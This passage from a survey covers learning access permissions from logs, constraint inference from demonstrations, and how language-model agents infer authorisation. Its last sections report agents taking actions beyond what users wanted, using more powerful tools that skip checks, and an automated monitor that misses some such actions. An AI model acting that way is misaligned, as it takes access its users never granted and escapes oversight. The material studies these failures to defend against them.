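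Such rules can be badly wrong. A professor's office may be next to an outside door that she and her students use more than anyone else. The program may then infer that people who use the outside door also enter her office, and suggest that she give them all access. Bauer and colleagues therefore score each rule. The score goes up when an owner accepts a suggestion based on the rule and down when the owner rejects one, and the program stops using rules whose scores fall too low.

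To check the results, they also asked each person in charge of a door which users on a list they would be willing to let in. The answers, together with the access people already had, gave a measured version of the intended policy, which most studies of policy mining lack.

With one reasonable choice of settings, the program correctly identified 58% of the permissions that owners were willing to give but had not yet given. Acting on its suggestions would have prevented 43% of the delays for users who arrived at a door without permission. People would not have spent more total time dealing with the system, because questions asked in advance would have replaced questions asked by users waiting in the corridor.

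The first percentage counts everyone an owner would admit, including people who may never want to come in. The second counts visits that people actually made, so it is closer to a measure of needed permissions. Both come from a simulation based on one small building, where colleagues shared most of the rooms and 22 of the 25 doors had more than one user.

Removing up to 20% of the users or doors from the data made the predictions only slightly worse, even in the worst case. But the program can't predict anything about a user or door with no data. This matters for rare permissions because the program relies on records of colleagues who have already used the door. If nobody has entered the emergency generator room in the past year, the program will have no rule that predicts access to it, and will never prompt the room's owner to decide who should have access.

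### Asking the system itself

Owners are busy and there may be millions of possible requests, so a learner might query the software instead. In *Learning Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Black-Box Systems*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh propose a method for learning what a system permits without examining its code. The learner makes requests, sees which ones the system allows, and works out the rules from the answers. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses its own examples. Valiant's learner also puts questions to an oracle, but here the oracle is the software rather than an administrator.

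Active queries can show whether an action that never appears in the log is permitted, which no log of permitted actions can do. If the hospital pharmacist has never opened the drugs register, one test request made in her name will show whether she is allowed to. A learner can test groups that never appear in the log in the same way, without waiting a year for the answer.

Testing whether an action is permitted takes some work. A request to delete a file may delete it, so the tester needs a copy of the system or a way to check a permission without using it. Google Cloud has a function for this called testIamPermissions, but it counts every permission tested as used. A program that regularly checks what it is allowed to do will therefore seem to need all the permissions it checks, and the recommendation tool may leave them in place.

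Testing a typical system also means checking an excessive number of accesses, as Iyer (2023) notes in *Mining And Black-Box Learning Of Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*. For web applications, the tester must first find out what kinds of data and users the application has. Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2023), in *Towards Automated Learning of Access Control Policies Enforced by Web Applications*, propose a way to infer this from outside as well.

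The answers to the learner's questions describe the enforced policy, however many it asks. If the system lets the pharmacist open the register, that could be a deliberate decision, a permission left over from her previous job, or a programming error. If it refuses her, someone may have decided to keep her out, or no one may have thought about her. Iyer points out that a system's controls may not match its documented policy. Queries can reveal a mismatch if such a document exists, but they can't show which of the two reflects what the organisation wants, or whether the pharmacist will need the register in December.

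In the 48-user organisation, the system's answers about the French technicians and the US secretaries are the opposite of those the organisation would give. A learner that queried the system about every user would reproduce the enforced policy exactly, including its mistakes. It would admit the four technicians and refuse 12 people whom the organisation wants to admit: the eight secretaries and the four US engineers who don't appear in the log.

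Someone who knows what the organisation wants can answer the same questions in very little time if the questions concern groups instead of individuals. *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework* (2024) measures the work of administering a policy by the number of such questions. It proves that policies which sort users and resources into domains can take less work to maintain than a table with a separate decision for each user and resource pair.

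Here, Rhapsody's policy already admits every engineer, the French managers and the French secretaries. The administrator asks whether French technicians should have the permission, and the answer is no. She then asks about US secretaries, and the answer is yes. Adding the eight US secretaries gives exactly the 28 users the organisation wants to admit. The policy refuses US managers and technicians by default, which is correct here, but an administrator who didn't know that would have to ask about them too.

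## What can a machine infer about prohibitions from demonstrations?

A log of permitted actions doesn't show how often people would have taken an action if they could. A robot that learns by watching people has a similar record, because each *demonstration* shows a safe way to do a task and none shows what to avoid. But the demonstrator's goal is often obvious, such as crossing a room quickly. If someone walks around an empty patch of floor when going straight across would be faster, something is probably keeping them off it.

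Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations is called *constraint learning*. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates it with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it. A program that learns in a simulator without the lion takes the lower bridge. If it also sees an expert take the longer route, it can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without learning about the lion.

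### How much an untaken path shows

Many researchers measure this evidence with the *maximum-entropy model*. It gives each path a *reward*, a number that is higher the better the path serves the demonstrator's goals. The probability of a path is then

P(path) = e^reward / (sum of e^reward over all allowed paths),

and forbidden paths have a probability of zero. Demonstrators in this model usually take good paths and sometimes take slightly worse ones. Each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

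Suppose a demonstrator makes five trips and each time takes a detour worth −6, when the only other path is a shortcut worth −4. If the shortcut is allowed, the chance of taking the detour on any one trip is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.119, and the chance of taking it all five times is 0.119⁵, or about 0.00002. If the shortcut is forbidden, the detour is the only path left, so the chance of taking it all five times is 1. The demonstrations are therefore about 41,500 times as likely with a prohibition as without one.

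If the other path is a longer route worth −12, the demonstrator would almost always choose the detour anyway. The chance of five detours is 0.99 if the longer route is allowed and 1 if it is prohibited, so the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about whether it is allowed.

| Reward of the untaken path | Chance of five detours if it is allowed | Chance if it is forbidden | Probability that it is forbidden, starting from even odds |
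|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00002 | 1 | 99.998% |
| −6 | 0.03 | 1 | 97% |
| −12 | 0.99 | 1 | 50.3% |

The earlier calculation about the four French technicians worked the same way, but it depended on *u*, the chance that somebody with the permission would have used it, which could not be found from the log. Here *u* can be calculated from the rewards. On each trip, a demonstrator has an 88% chance of taking the shortcut if it is permitted, and a 0.25% chance of taking the long way round if that is permitted. Starting from even odds, two trips that avoid the shortcut are enough for 95% confidence that it is forbidden. Reaching the same confidence about the long way round would take about 1,200 trips that avoid it.

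The model also has a setting, β, for how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward. It multiplies every reward, so a low β describes someone who often takes poor paths. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, the evidence against the shortcut falls from 41,500:1 to 54:1. The evidence against the long way round rises from almost nothing to 9:1, because a careless demonstrator would probably have taken that route at least once.

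### Demonstrators who always take the cheapest path

As β grows, the model approaches a demonstrator who never makes a mistake. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from this case. If a demonstrator always chooses the best allowed path, then any better path to the same goal must break a rule somewhere.

A path crosses many cells of a map, so knowing that the path breaks a rule doesn't show which cell is forbidden. Chou and colleagues' program therefore looks for more efficient paths that differ from the demonstration in only a few cells. If only one cell is different, that cell must be forbidden. The program then searches for maps that mark every demonstrated cell as safe and at least one cell on each more efficient path as forbidden.

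One experiment tried to infer prohibitions from demonstrations on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. There are about 34 million ways to mark the cells as safe or forbidden.

| Demonstrations | Possible maps, using only the cells visited | Possible maps, also using cheaper paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

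The middle column shows the open-world reading of a log. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, and each could be safe or forbidden, which leaves 2⁸ possible maps. Reasoning about lower-cost paths determines the status of six of these cells. At least one of the other two is forbidden, but every lower-cost path through either cell also crosses the other, so further demonstrations can't show whether one or both are forbidden.

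Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. Their method can establish with certainty that a place is forbidden only if it lies within the distance the demonstrator can move in one time step from the edge of the forbidden area. Any path to the middle has to cross the edge first, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why nobody went further. Similarly, if a hospital clerk must open a patient's record to reach the psychiatric notes, a ban on opening the record would explain why she never reads the notes, and her behaviour wouldn't show whether the notes themselves are also forbidden.

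A demonstration can also reveal nothing about prohibitions. If the demonstrator wants to minimize distance and walks in a straight line, there is no shorter path that they might have avoided because it was prohibited.

People don't always find the lowest-cost path, so Chou and colleagues adapted the method for drivers in a simulator. The adapted method treats a path as certainly forbidden if its cost is less than 90% of the driver's. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that it is forbidden falls linearly from 1 to 0, so a path with a 5% lower cost has a 50% chance of being forbidden. The resulting map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

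### Which prohibition explains the detour?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model to rank possible prohibitions. Let *C* be a set of prohibitions that forbids none of the *N* demonstrated paths, and let *Z*(*C*) be the sum of e^reward over the paths that *C* still allows. The probability of the demonstrations is

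P(demonstrations | *C*) = (product of e^reward over the demonstrated paths) / *Z*(*C*)^*N*.

The numerator is the same for every such *C*, so the score is highest when *Z*(*C*) is smallest. Each newly forbidden path removes a term from *Z*(*C*), and the largest terms belong to high-reward paths. The set that forbids everything nobody demonstrated therefore scores highest. This set is the robot's equivalent of a policy that copies the log. Modeling the demonstrator's goals doesn't rule it out, because the goals only determine which prohibitions raise the score most.

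Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by adding one simple prohibition at a time, such as a single cell, a type of move or all cells of one colour. They always add the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. Suppose our demonstrator could have taken either the shortcut or the long way round. Forbidding the shortcut improves their measure of fit by about 2.1, and then forbidding the long way round improves it by only 0.0025. With the threshold of 0.1 that they used in their main examples, the program forbids the shortcut and stops.

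A bad prohibition can still pass the threshold. If the only alternative to the detour were a path worth −8, forbidding that path would improve the fit by 0.13, which is enough for the program to forbid it. But a demonstrator who was free to use the path would have a 53% chance of taking the detour all five times. By design, the measure doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so the program would add the same prohibition after a single detour.

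In a test on a grid of 81 cells with 100 simulated demonstrations, the program inferred only correct prohibitions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the program inferred prohibitions that fitted the demonstrations closely, but many were false.

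Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the walkers' reward from trips across the same floor without the obstacle. This step is useful, but it requires data from a period when the rule did not apply. The program found the obstacle, though it missed some of its cells and marked three free cells as part of it.

These inferences fail if a demonstrator breaks the rule. If even one path crosses a forbidden cell, the program will never forbid that cell, just as one misuse in an access log can become a permission.

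### From grids to robots

A robot's position and speed can take any value, so a program can't check its possible states one by one. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of cells with a neural network that classifies states as allowed or forbidden. Their program first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current prohibitions. It then adjusts the network to forbid states that it visited but the expert didn't, with a small penalty to discourage unnecessary prohibitions. It repeats these steps until it behaves like the expert.

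In one experiment, a program earned points for driving onto tiles along a rectangular track. It found that moving back and forth on one tile earned more than going round. After learning from the demonstrations of an expert that went round the track, the program went round too. In another experiment, simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden wall stood at position −3. They learned not to go past it.

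Anwar and colleagues then gave the learned prohibition to two different robots, one with two disabled legs. Both did as well as an expert. Prohibitions from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but robots using them earned less reward than robots that ignored the wall. The simpler methods had apparently forbidden far too much. As with mined policies, counting only violations would not have revealed this problem.

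*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) points out that methods like this can mistake safe states for forbidden ones when the program and the expert visit the same states. The paper's method treats the demonstrated states as known positives and the states on higher-reward paths as unlabelled. An unlabelled state counts as forbidden if it is far enough from every demonstration, and a neural network learns the boundary from these examples.

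The user chooses how far is far enough. If the distance is set to zero, nearly every state that nobody demonstrated counts as forbidden. Peng and Billard admit that the choice can be tricky, but they consider some such setting generally unavoidable because infinitely many sets of prohibitions fit the same demonstrations. This setting has the same role as the weights and thresholds in policy mining.

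These methods let a program try out actions in a simulator or the real world, where it may break the rules it is trying to learn. Anwar and colleagues hoped that later work would learn from logs alone, for systems such as plant controllers that are hard to simulate. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) comes close to this and uses only safe demonstrations. An earlier method, ICSDICE, also worked from stored data but needed examples of behaviour that might be unsafe.

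Zhang and colleagues' program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, makes random changes to the actions, and predicts what would have happened. If a changed version would have earned more reward, counting what the robot could still earn afterwards, the program treats it as probably forbidden. They prove that this is correct if the expert's path is the best one allowed and the predictions are exact, because the expert would have made the change if it were allowed. They don't expect either condition to hold exactly in practice.

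If a robot stops where moving further would earn more reward, it has probably reached a limit. Zhang and colleagues had a program assume that the limit was a single wall at an unknown position. From one demonstration, the program placed the wall at −2.98 for one robot, when the true position was −3. For another robot, it placed the wall at −2.05. The program can't place the wall anywhere the robot went, so the second robot must have stayed almost a full unit away from the limit.

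In four mazes with obstacles of unknown shape, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. However, Zhang and colleagues marked the most suspicious 15% of the map as forbidden for every method, so the test measures how well a method locates the forbidden areas but not whether it can estimate their size. In the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, a planner using the inferred map spent 8% of its time in the forbidden area, compared with 14% for ICSDICE and none with the true map.

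On five harder robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with ICSDICE. In one task, violations per 1,000 steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8, although the ICSDICE results varied widely between runs. The method is an advance because a robot no longer has to do something dangerous to learn that it is forbidden. The main experiments still depend on knowing the reward, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

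### When nobody knows the goals

Many combinations of rewards and prohibitions can explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says researchers generally deal with this by assuming they know the reward, then looking for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still assumes a known reward in its problem statement.

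In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) work out which behaviour must be safe instead of inferring which actions are forbidden. They assume that each rule limits a weighted total of measurable features of behaviour, such as time spent in certain places, and that every demonstrator stays within these limits.

Suppose one delivery driver spends 10 minutes a day in bus lanes and none in loading bays, another spends 20 minutes in loading bays and none in bus lanes, and both obey the rules. If each rule caps a weighted total of the two times, a third driver who spends 5 minutes in bus lanes and 10 in loading bays must also obey the rules, even if we don't know the weights or the caps. Her total under each rule is halfway between theirs, so it can't exceed a cap that they both respect.

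A driver who spends 10 minutes in bus lanes and 20 in loading bays might not be safe. If each minute in a bus lane counts double and the cap is 20, the first two drivers are at the cap and this one is at 40. Lindner and colleagues prove that the mixtures of demonstrated behaviour form the largest set that anyone can guarantee is safe without further assumptions. This set is the closure from learning theory, with caps on weighted totals as the candidate rules.

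The guarantee doesn't depend on the demonstrators' goals or even their competence. But it offers little help with yes-or-no permissions. If the features count individual requests, the guaranteed set never includes an unlogged one. For example, if no demonstrator has opened the drugs register, no mixture of their behaviour opens it either. To include unlogged requests, an analyst would have to use broader features, such as "opens any pharmacy record", and assume that the rules treat all the requests a feature covers the same way.

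Lindner and colleagues tested their method at a simulated road junction. It learned from cars turning left and right, then had to go straight on, which no demonstration had shown. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When it couldn't find a plan within the safe set, it stopped before the junction and waited. This fallback, the driving equivalent of default deny, earned no reward.

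### A prohibition or a dislike?

Lindner and colleagues compared their method with simpler programs that treat every prohibition as a strong dislike. These programs subtract points from paths that the demonstrator avoids, then choose the path with the highest total. At the junction, they usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars when that earned more reward. They broke the rules much more often when given a new goal, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

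In the path example, suppose the demonstrator is free to take the shortcut but dislikes it enough to subtract 10 points, which makes it worth −14. The chance of five detours is then 0.998, compared with 1 under a prohibition, so no realistic number of demonstrations would separate the two explanations. Then suppose the detour closes and the only other route is worth −20. Someone who merely dislikes the shortcut will almost certainly take it, while someone who is forbidden to use it will take the other route. A program that has stored the prohibition as a 10-point penalty will take the shortcut and break the rule.

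A learner can also make the opposite error and mistake a dislike for a prohibition. It will then refuse to use the shortcut in an emergency, even though the shortcut is permitted.

In some cases, no penalty can guarantee that a program follows the rule. Suppose a rule lets drivers use a bus lane on at most half of their trips, and a sensible driver uses it on exactly half. A program will use the bus lane on every trip if it is still more attractive than the road after the penalty, and never if it is less attractive. If the two are equally attractive, using the bus lane on half of trips is among the best choices, but so is using it on every trip, which breaks the rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that a penalty can fail in this way. They also prove that two demonstrators with different goals may follow the same rule even though no single penalty explains them both. Chou and colleagues had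 already warned that treating a rule as a penalty makes it unclear whether a demonstrator was avoiding the penalty or just taking a path it preferred anyway.

### What transfers to a new machine

Even a genuine prohibition may not carry over to a different vehicle. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint learning recovers a set that contains both the states in which something has gone wrong and the states from which failure is inevitable.

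A careful lorry driver avoids hitting a wall and also avoids approaching it too fast to stop. At 72 kilometres an hour, a lorry that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, while a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres. A learner that has only watched lorries will infer that nobody may drive at that speed within 40 metres of the wall, which is stricter than the car needs. A learner that has only watched cars will infer a limit of 25 metres, and a lorry that waits until then to brake will crash.

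The rule "don't hit the wall" is the same for both vehicles, but the demonstrations also reflect what each vehicle can do. Transferring the rule requires separating it from those abilities.

### Habit, caution and missing information

The shortcut calculation assumed that the learner knew the demonstrator's reward, that the demonstrator knew about the shortcut, and that each trip was a fresh choice. Without these assumptions, five detours can be much weaker evidence than 41,500 to 1.

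| Circumstances that the learner overlooks | Evidence that the shortcut is forbidden |
|---|---|
| None | 41,500 to 1 |
| The demonstrator chose once and then repeated the trip out of habit | 8.4 to 1 |
| The detour passes a café, which adds 3 points | 4.8 to 1 |
| The demonstrator dislikes the shortcut by 5 points | 1.3 to 1 |
| The demonstrator doesn't know that the shortcut exists | 1 to 1 |

A learner that overlooks any of these will still arrive at 41,500 to 1. More demonstrations make the problem worse, because the learner becomes more confident with every trip while the real evidence from a habit stays at 8.4 to 1.

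A demonstrator's caution causes a related error. If people may walk as close as one metre to a machine but the demonstrator always keeps two metres away, the extra metre will look forbidden. Allowing for imperfect demonstrators helps somewhat. Peng and Billard's method lets the user set how far below the best possible reward a demonstration may fall. With an allowance of 10%, an alternative must earn at least 11% more reward than the demonstration before the program treats it as possibly forbidden. But a large allowance also makes the program miss real prohibitions that reduce the demonstrator's reward only slightly.

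Some caution is a response to risk rather than to a rule. If the shortcut is worth −4 when nothing goes wrong but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing another 30 points, its average value is −7, and a sensible person would take the detour even if no rule required it. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the maximum-entropy method to uncertain outcomes and estimate the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the prohibitions. This addresses risks in the learner's model, but if the model omits a risk, the learner would still mistake the demonstrator's caution for evidence of a rule.

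### What a log miner would need

Suppose a hospital pharmacist needs to know how much of a controlled drug is in stock. She could read the register herself in two minutes, but each time she asks a colleague and waits ten. If saving those eight minutes is worth two points of reward to her, each occasion is 8.4 to 1 evidence that she isn't allowed to open the register, and two occasions together are 70 to 1 evidence.

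An ordinary access log contains none of this. It shows the colleague opening the register, but that fits equally well with the pharmacist having permission and, because of how the work is divided, no reason to use it. To tell the two explanations apart, a miner would need a record of the tasks people were doing, such as work orders or duty rosters, and of the requests they made for each task. It would also need to know which other requests would have completed the task, and how much time or trouble they would have saved. Researchers usually supply the reward in robotics experiments, but few organisations have written down anything comparable for their staff.

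Some methods don't need to know the goal. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes safe behaviour with a decision tree built from the demonstrations, and doesn't need a simulator either. The tree is easy to read, but a miner using this approach would again have to decide how far to generalise from the logged cases, without any evidence from detours.

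An administrator could also arrange more informative demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for choosing a demonstrator's start and end points so that the route reveals as much as possible about the limits. The hospital could likewise ask the pharmacist to do a practice stocktaking and watch whether she opens the register, though it would usually be quicker to ask her whether she is allowed to open it.

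Detours can provide evidence that a log of successes and refusals can't. If the software would refuse the pharmacist, her detour reflects the enforced policy. But if the software would let her in and she still waits for her colleague, she may be following a rule that nobody programmed. In the 48-user organisation, the French technicians have the permission although the organisation doesn't want them to. If they regularly took a slower route when using the permission would have saved them time, that would provide evidence about the intended policy that their missing log entries alone don't.

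## How do language-model agents infer what they are authorised to do?

Like the French technicians, a *language-model agent*, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools, often holds permissions it isn't meant to use, because its credentials usually allow far more than any one task requires. It has to infer what its user wants from the request, written in ordinary language, and perhaps from a record of actions the user approved before.

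### Credentials and authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store their projects in "repositories". With one broad type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository that the user can open. For a user with 50 repositories, the token permits about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two of them, both read-only.

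Here the token sets the enforced policy, the user's wishes are the intended policy, and the two tools are the needed permissions. As in a hospital, any of the three can include something that another leaves out. The user may be happy to let the assistant look at a second repository that the task doesn't require. Another task may need something the user refuses to share, such as a passport number.

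An agent can hold a credential for an action it isn't authorised to take. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each action has to fall within what a particular person delegated for a particular task. An employer that deploys an agent can also forbid something its user asks for, and may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't authorised to use.

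A log of the agent's actions is poor evidence of what the user authorised, because it mostly records what the agent tried to do. Logs from an operating system's learning mode have the same problem, since they mostly record what a program tried to do.

### What an approval history contains

Many agents ask the user before taking a risky step, and the answers build up into an approval history. Unlike most access logs, this history records refusals, and they come from a person rather than from software that applies an old rule. But it covers only actions that the agent proposed and that the software stopped to ask about:

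rate of recorded refusals = rate of proposals × share that trigger a question × chance that the user says no

If an agent never proposes deleting a database, its user will never have refused to allow it, even if they would object. Refusals will also be missing for actions the agent can take without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists reading and searching files among the actions that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, allows without a further check. The user's past answers therefore don't show which files they would rather keep private.

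When users are asked to approve an action, they nearly always say yes. The same article, from March 2026, puts the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. When Claude Code presents whole plans instead of single actions, users reject 39% of the plans. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people approve single actions from habit. The percentages don't establish this, because most of the single actions are routine and a user may reject a plan for being badly designed.

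Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each coding session, replaced the text of one question with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more questions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might refuse more often. Anthropic also published these figures to explain why it was replacing the questions with an automatic check. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with testers approving commands out of habit.

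If real users behave even roughly like this, an approval is much weaker evidence than a refusal. Suppose users approve 99% of the actions they want and, matching the testers' average, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approval then raises the probability that the user wanted the action from 50% to only 53%, while a refusal raises the probability that the user did not want it from 50% to 93%. After 50 questions, an approval barely changes the odds.

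### From one approval to "always allow"

Users who tire of permission requests can tell the software to stop asking. Suppose an agent asks to run a Python program that renames files, and the user clicks "always allow". The approval fits at least three rules: allow this exact command, allow any command that starts Python, or allow any command. A single approval doesn't show which rule is right, so the choice depends on the options the software offers and how much the user wants to avoid being asked again.

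A rule that lets an agent run Python permits almost everything, even though it looks modest, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users have one of these broad rules.

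A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission questions turned off. Claude Code also has a command that searches past sessions for harmless actions that repeatedly triggered these questions, then suggests a list of actions to allow. This is small-scale policy mining, with the user reviewing the result.

### Predicting what a user would share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could learn to answer permission questions about personal data on the user's behalf. For example, may an agent booking a flight pass on the user's date of birth?

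The study asked 205 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 scenarios from a pool of 65 covering eight areas of life, including finance, travel and health. For each piece of data that the assistant asked to share with a tool, the participant chose "always share", "share this time", "don't share this time" or "never share". (OpenAI's custom versions of ChatGPT offered the same choices except the last, so users could permit sharing permanently but not refuse it permanently.) In five of the 20 scenarios, the assistant also asked for data that the tool did not need.

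Participants chose "always share" most often for entertainment (56% of the time) and least often for finance (22%). They often shared more than necessary, and nobody gave exactly the permissions that the tools required. When they wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it 78% of the time. Even when they recognised the data as unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time.

That last result concerns permissions the tool needed, but withholding them isn't always a mistake. Participants withheld a child's name in 65% of cases, and many of those who held back sensitive data had said they were worried about privacy in that area. Wu and colleagues count this as granting too little permission, but it may be what the participants intended.

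For the prediction test, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers and dropped participants who had given such answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions (5,244 grants and 2,319 refusals) by 181 people. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, predicted each participant's decisions from their age range, education, sex, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. It also received the most confident predictions of a second program, which were based on the decisions of participants with similar answers. Wu and colleagues divided each person's scenarios into five parts and predicted the decisions in each part from those in the other four.

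| Information about the user's past decisions | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly granted | Grants wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Answers to 1–4 scenarios | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| All available answers (4–16 scenarios) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| For comparison: grant everything | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison in the last row follows from the counts of grants and refusals. It shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide, because without any history the predictor is less accurate than a program that shares everything, but it protects far more of what people wanted to keep private.

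With the full history, the two error rates are nearly equal, but they apply to different numbers of decisions. The predictor wrongly withheld about 776 permissions and wrongly granted about 352. Every wrongly granted permission covered data that somebody had said never to share. The wrongly withheld permissions matter too, because a task often needs several pieces of data. If each piece had an independent 14.8% chance of being withheld, a task that needed three would lack at least one 38% of the time.

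When Wu and colleagues let the predictor answer only when it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only about 26% of the questions and left the rest to the user. The errors were uneven. For 37% of participants, the predictor granted nothing they had refused. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, it was right only 49% of the time. It wrongly withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people were willing to share them. Caution is sensible with payment details, and the expected-cost rule for log miners would likewise require more confidence for a bank account than for a taste in films.

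The test was easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues left out the "this time" answers, which the study's averages suggest were more than half of the total. Those are probably the cases where people were least sure. The researchers also say that their later analyses cover only data that the tools needed. If those analyses include the prediction test, the test contained no requests from an assistant asking for more data than the tools needed, which is when a user most needs protection.

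Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce what people choose. If somebody shares unnecessary data because they misunderstand what a tool requires, the program will learn to share it for them.

### Reading permission off the task

A system can also infer from the request which permissions the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the combination.

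Noyan compared three classifiers on 100 tasks held out from training. The first counts words and short phrases. The second is Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model that received six examples. The third is RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan trained on the other 500 tasks.

| Classifier | Tasks given at least one unneeded permission | Tasks denied at least one needed permission |
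|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a model would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and the share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, was at least 90%. Neither language model met this standard at any setting. RoBERTa-large could reach 94% correct grants, but then 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission. Haiku's most generous setting still left 10% of tasks without one, and its share of correct grants fell to 70%. With only 100 test tasks, each of these figures could be off by several percentage points.

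In the evaluation, role limits alone removed 28% of the risk of granting every permission, weighted by how dangerous each permission is. Role limits and the classifier together removed 84%. Noyan warns that this figure means little without the share of tasks that lack a permission they need, because a system that granted nothing would remove 100% of the risk.

These error rates aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because Noyan counted whole tasks and checked them against what the work required, while Wu and colleagues counted individual decisions and checked them against what users said. A classifier that passed Noyan's test could still share data that the user wanted to keep private.

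*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a stricter system, PAUTH, which authorises only the operations that the task text implies. The request "pay the plumber what I owe him" doesn't state the amount, but an agent can look up the invoice and submit "pay the plumber £180", which is specific enough to check. If the text is still too vague, the user gets a question. The test set contains 100 tasks and 634 calls that depart from them, for example by changing the amount or the recipient. It also includes vague versions of the tasks, for which the right result is to block the call. This approach involves less guessing but requires users or their agents to be more precise.

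Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code uses a language model to decide whether the user authorised each action that might do harm, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic instructs the model to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is the closure principle of residual prohibition. For example, a request to "clean up my branches", meaning old lines of work in a project, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

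In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for permission, such as a single approval of a similar action.

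### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent may still have several ways to do a task within the limits that any of these systems sets. Suppose a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. One tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. Another writes directly to the database and skips them. The agent has technical permission to use either tool, and the user didn't say which to use.

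*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test made up of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can complete it. The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The main measure is how often an agent uses a more powerful tool while it still has an ordinary one left to try.

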